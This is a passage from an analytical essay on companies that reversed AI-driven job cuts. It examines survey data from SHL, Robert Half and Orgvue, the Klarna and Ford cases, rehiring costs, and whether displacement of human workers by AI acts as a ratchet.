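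SHL's figure is sometimes mistaken for the share of replaced workers whose employers want them back. The headline of Hong's article contains this error, although the text describes the figure correctly. SHL's survey could not reliably estimate that share, because it sampled only people with jobs. For example, if AI replaced 100 people and their employer took back 20, while 40 found work elsewhere and 40 remained unemployed, the true rate of return would be 20 percent. A survey of employed people would reach only the 60 with jobs and find a rate of 33 percent.

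### Surveys of employers

Surveys of employers avoid that problem because firms report what they did after cutting jobs. In July 2026, the staffing company Robert Half found that 32 percent of US hiring managers whose organizations had cut jobs because of AI later had to reinstate the same or similar roles. SmarterArticles reports that a September 2025 survey of 300 US human resources managers by Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software, also found that 32 percent of organizations had rehired after cutting jobs because they expected AI to save money.

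| Survey | Group behind the percentage | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHL, US | Employed adults | People who say AI replaced them and their employer asked them back | 19.1% |
| SHL, UK | Employed adults | Same | 13% |
| Robert Half, July 2026 | Hiring managers at organizations that cut jobs because of AI | Organizations that reinstated the same or similar roles | 32% |
| Orgvue, September 2025 | Organizations that cut jobs expecting savings from AI | Organizations that rehired | 32% |

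Robert Half and Orgvue both count firms rather than jobs, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. A firm that cut 100 positions and restored one counts as much as a firm that restored them all. If 100 firms each cut 100 jobs and 32 of them each restored ten, about a third of the firms would have reversed cuts, but only 3.2 percent of the jobs would have come back.

Robert Half has also described its results in ways that are hard to compare. *The AI hiring paradox*, based on more than 2,000 hiring managers, states that three in ten employers eliminated positions after implementing AI and later added them back. Read literally, this means that at least 30 percent of all employers cut jobs after adopting AI. But in an October 2025 Gartner survey of 321 customer service leaders, cited in TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026), only 20 percent had reduced their staff because of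 AI, and customer service is one of the kinds of work most exposed to it. Robert Half's figure is therefore more likely to be a share of the employers that had made cuts. The company earns money when firms hire, so it benefits from the message that they still need people.

Personnel records are less vulnerable to loose wording and faulty memories. According to TechSpot, an analysis of records on 2.4 million workers at 142 companies found that the rehiring of former employees has risen steadily in recent times. The records cover all rehiring, so they can't show how much followed AI cuts. Rehiring figures would also leave out jobs that firms restored but gave to new people.

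Forecasts often appear alongside these surveys and can make the evidence seem stronger than it is. Gartner predicts that by 2029 employers will rehire 30 percent of the workers they replaced with AI, and Forrester predicted in late 2025 that firms would quietly reverse about half of the layoffs they attributed to AI. There is no reliable figure for the overall share of firms that have reversed AI-driven cuts, or for the share of those jobs that have been restored.

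### What a reversal proves

A genuine reversal refutes the strictest version of the ratchet claim, that firms can't undo AI-driven job cuts at all. Ford reversed course by bringing in experienced people from outside its current staff, an option that the models of skill loss leave out.

These cases do not rule out the weaker version of a ratchet, in which going back is possible but becomes harder. Human participation can fall steadily even when employers partly reverse their cuts. Suppose an insurer has 100 claims handlers, cuts them to 60 because of AI, and restores 15 after complaints. Two years later it buys a better model, cuts the 75 handlers to 50, and restores 10. After correcting both mistakes, it has 60 handlers, down from 100.

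Whether that is a ratchet depends on why the insurer stopped rehiring when it did. If AI does the remaining work well, the insurer has adopted a useful tool, and reversible diffusion predicts the same result. If the insurer wanted 90 handlers after the first round of complaints and could find only 75, its earlier cut has limited what it can do now. Comparing it with a similar insurer just starting to adopt AI would help show which explanation is right.

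For Klarna, the innocent explanation looks more likely. The chatbot still handles easy questions, and Klarna has reported no difficulty finding people for the rest. It says satisfaction scores for the new agents are high. However, it is hiring for only a small part of the work that people used to do, so the case doesn't show what would happen if it needed a thousand more agents at once.

Employer surveys contain a little evidence that human oversight sometimes returns as well. Among the hiring managers who told Robert Half that their organizations had reinstated roles, 38 percent said the work needed more human oversight and quality control than expected. That is about 12 percent of all managers whose organizations had cut jobs because of AI. This finding supports the prediction that firms increase checking after a disappointment, although nobody measured whether the people they hired caught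 more errors.

### The price of getting people back

If there is a ratchet, returning to human work should get harder the longer a firm has relied on AI. SHL's survey gives some idea of how hard it is to rehire workers, but not of how that changes over time. Among people who said their employer had replaced them and asked them back, 51 percent would want a substantial pay increase, 42 percent would want written job security guarantees, and 40 percent would want to know how the employer planned to use AI in their role. Only 8 percent, about 26 of roughly 326 people, would refuse under any circumstances.

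A job cut could be harder to reverse even if nobody has lost any skill, because former employees may ask for higher pay to return. Suppose an employee earns $50,000 a year and an AI system does the same work equally well. Before the cut, the firm would choose the employee whenever the system cost more than $50,000 a year. After the cut, the former employee asks for $60,000 because the firm might dismiss them again, so the firm has a reason to keep the system until it costs more than $60,000. This hysteresis comes entirely from lost trust. It disappears if the firm can hire someone equally good for $50,000, so it should be strongest for jobs that depend on knowing a particular company.

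In Robert Half's survey, 40 percent of managers whose organizations had reinstated roles said that the positions required institutional knowledge or context that AI couldn't replace. A newcomer would also lack that knowledge, which is consistent with Ford's use of former employees.

SHL recorded what people would want, which may differ from what they would accept if they needed the income. It also left out anyone who had retired or was still looking for work. Most importantly for this test, neither SHL nor Robert Half reported whether rehiring became more expensive or slower as time passed after the cut. Ford took about three years to assemble its engineers, but nobody can tell whether it would have been faster had it relied on automation for less time, because there is no similar company that did so to compare it with.

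Some firms may restore the work on cheaper terms. TechSpot reports Forrester's prediction that most companies would move the restored jobs to countries with lower wages, and Gartner's that half of the businesses that cut customer service staff would refill the positions under different names by 2027. Klarna has already restored some work as a different kind of job, by recruiting part-time staff. These arrangements make it easier for a firm to stop relying on AI, which counts against a ratchet toward more AI use. They do much less for the people who lost the original jobs, and a new team abroad may lack the knowledge that made the firm want people back.

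### The cases nobody hears about

Reported reversals are an unrepresentative sample. Klarna's change of course was newsworthy because the company had boasted about replacing agents with AI. Most firms have no reason to publicize a mistake. SHL's Lucy Beaumont told Bussewitz that shareholders may have liked the original cuts, which gives managers a reason to restore jobs quietly. Firms may also abandon a cut before anyone loses a job. Canadian HR Reporter, citing Reuters, describes internal plans at Meta for far deeper AI-driven cuts than the 10 percent of staff it laid off in May 2026. Meta did not carry out the deeper cuts, so there was nobody to rehire from them.

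The opposite bias matters more for the gradual disempowerment hypothesis. A firm that wants its people back and can't get them will probably keep using AI and have nothing to announce, so outsiders can't distinguish it from a firm that is happy with its AI. Even a perfect count of completed reversals would therefore be weak evidence of how many firms want to reverse their cuts but can't.

Job ads could help distinguish firms that are stuck with their cuts from firms that are satisfied with them. A stuck firm might advertise positions it had eliminated, leave them open for months and keep raising the salary, while a satisfied firm would not advertise them. Researchers could also ask managers in surveys whether they had tried to restore a role and failed. Robert Half's published results cover restored roles but give no figure for failed attempts.

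### Did the AI fail, and has it improved since?

Poor AI performance was only one reason firms restored jobs. Ford's tools fell short, and complaints at Klarna concerned difficult questions. But in Robert Half's survey, 39 percent of managers whose organizations had reinstated roles cited increased business demand, which can require more staff even if AI works as planned.

Many of the original cuts also seem to have been based on forecasts. Nita Chhinzer, who studies human resources at the University of Guelph, told Canadian HR Reporter that companies were cutting jobs before the expected savings had appeared. Some of the pressure to act early comes from rivals. In an IBM survey that Ivanova cites, 64 percent of chief executives said the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value.

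The reversals are encouraging evidence about anticipatory disinvestment because they show that firms don't always wait for AI to catch up with their expectations. They are limited evidence about dependence, because Klarna changed course little more than a year after announcing what its chatbot could do, and both Klarna and Ford could still find people with the right skills. They don't show what would happen if AI did a job well for ten years and then became worse or more expensive.

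Better models could also undo the reversals. Of the three companies, only Klarna has much of a public record since its reversal, and it has continued to shrink. Soon after the May 2025 headlines, Siemiatkowski said the company was giving AI more customer service work, according to OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO*. Staff numbers later fell largely because Klarna didn't replace people who left, so there was no second round of layoffs to attribute to a better model. Siemiatkowski still argues that human contact will remain vital in customer service. It is unclear whether Ford or Commonwealth Bank has since cut any of the jobs it restored.

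Employers across the economy are attributing more job cuts to AI. Challenger's count of these cuts averaged about 4,600 a month in 2025 and about 12,100 a month in the first ten months of 2026. Some of the increase may only reflect a greater willingness to blame AI, but nothing in the count suggests that the well-publicized reversals have made other firms more cautious.
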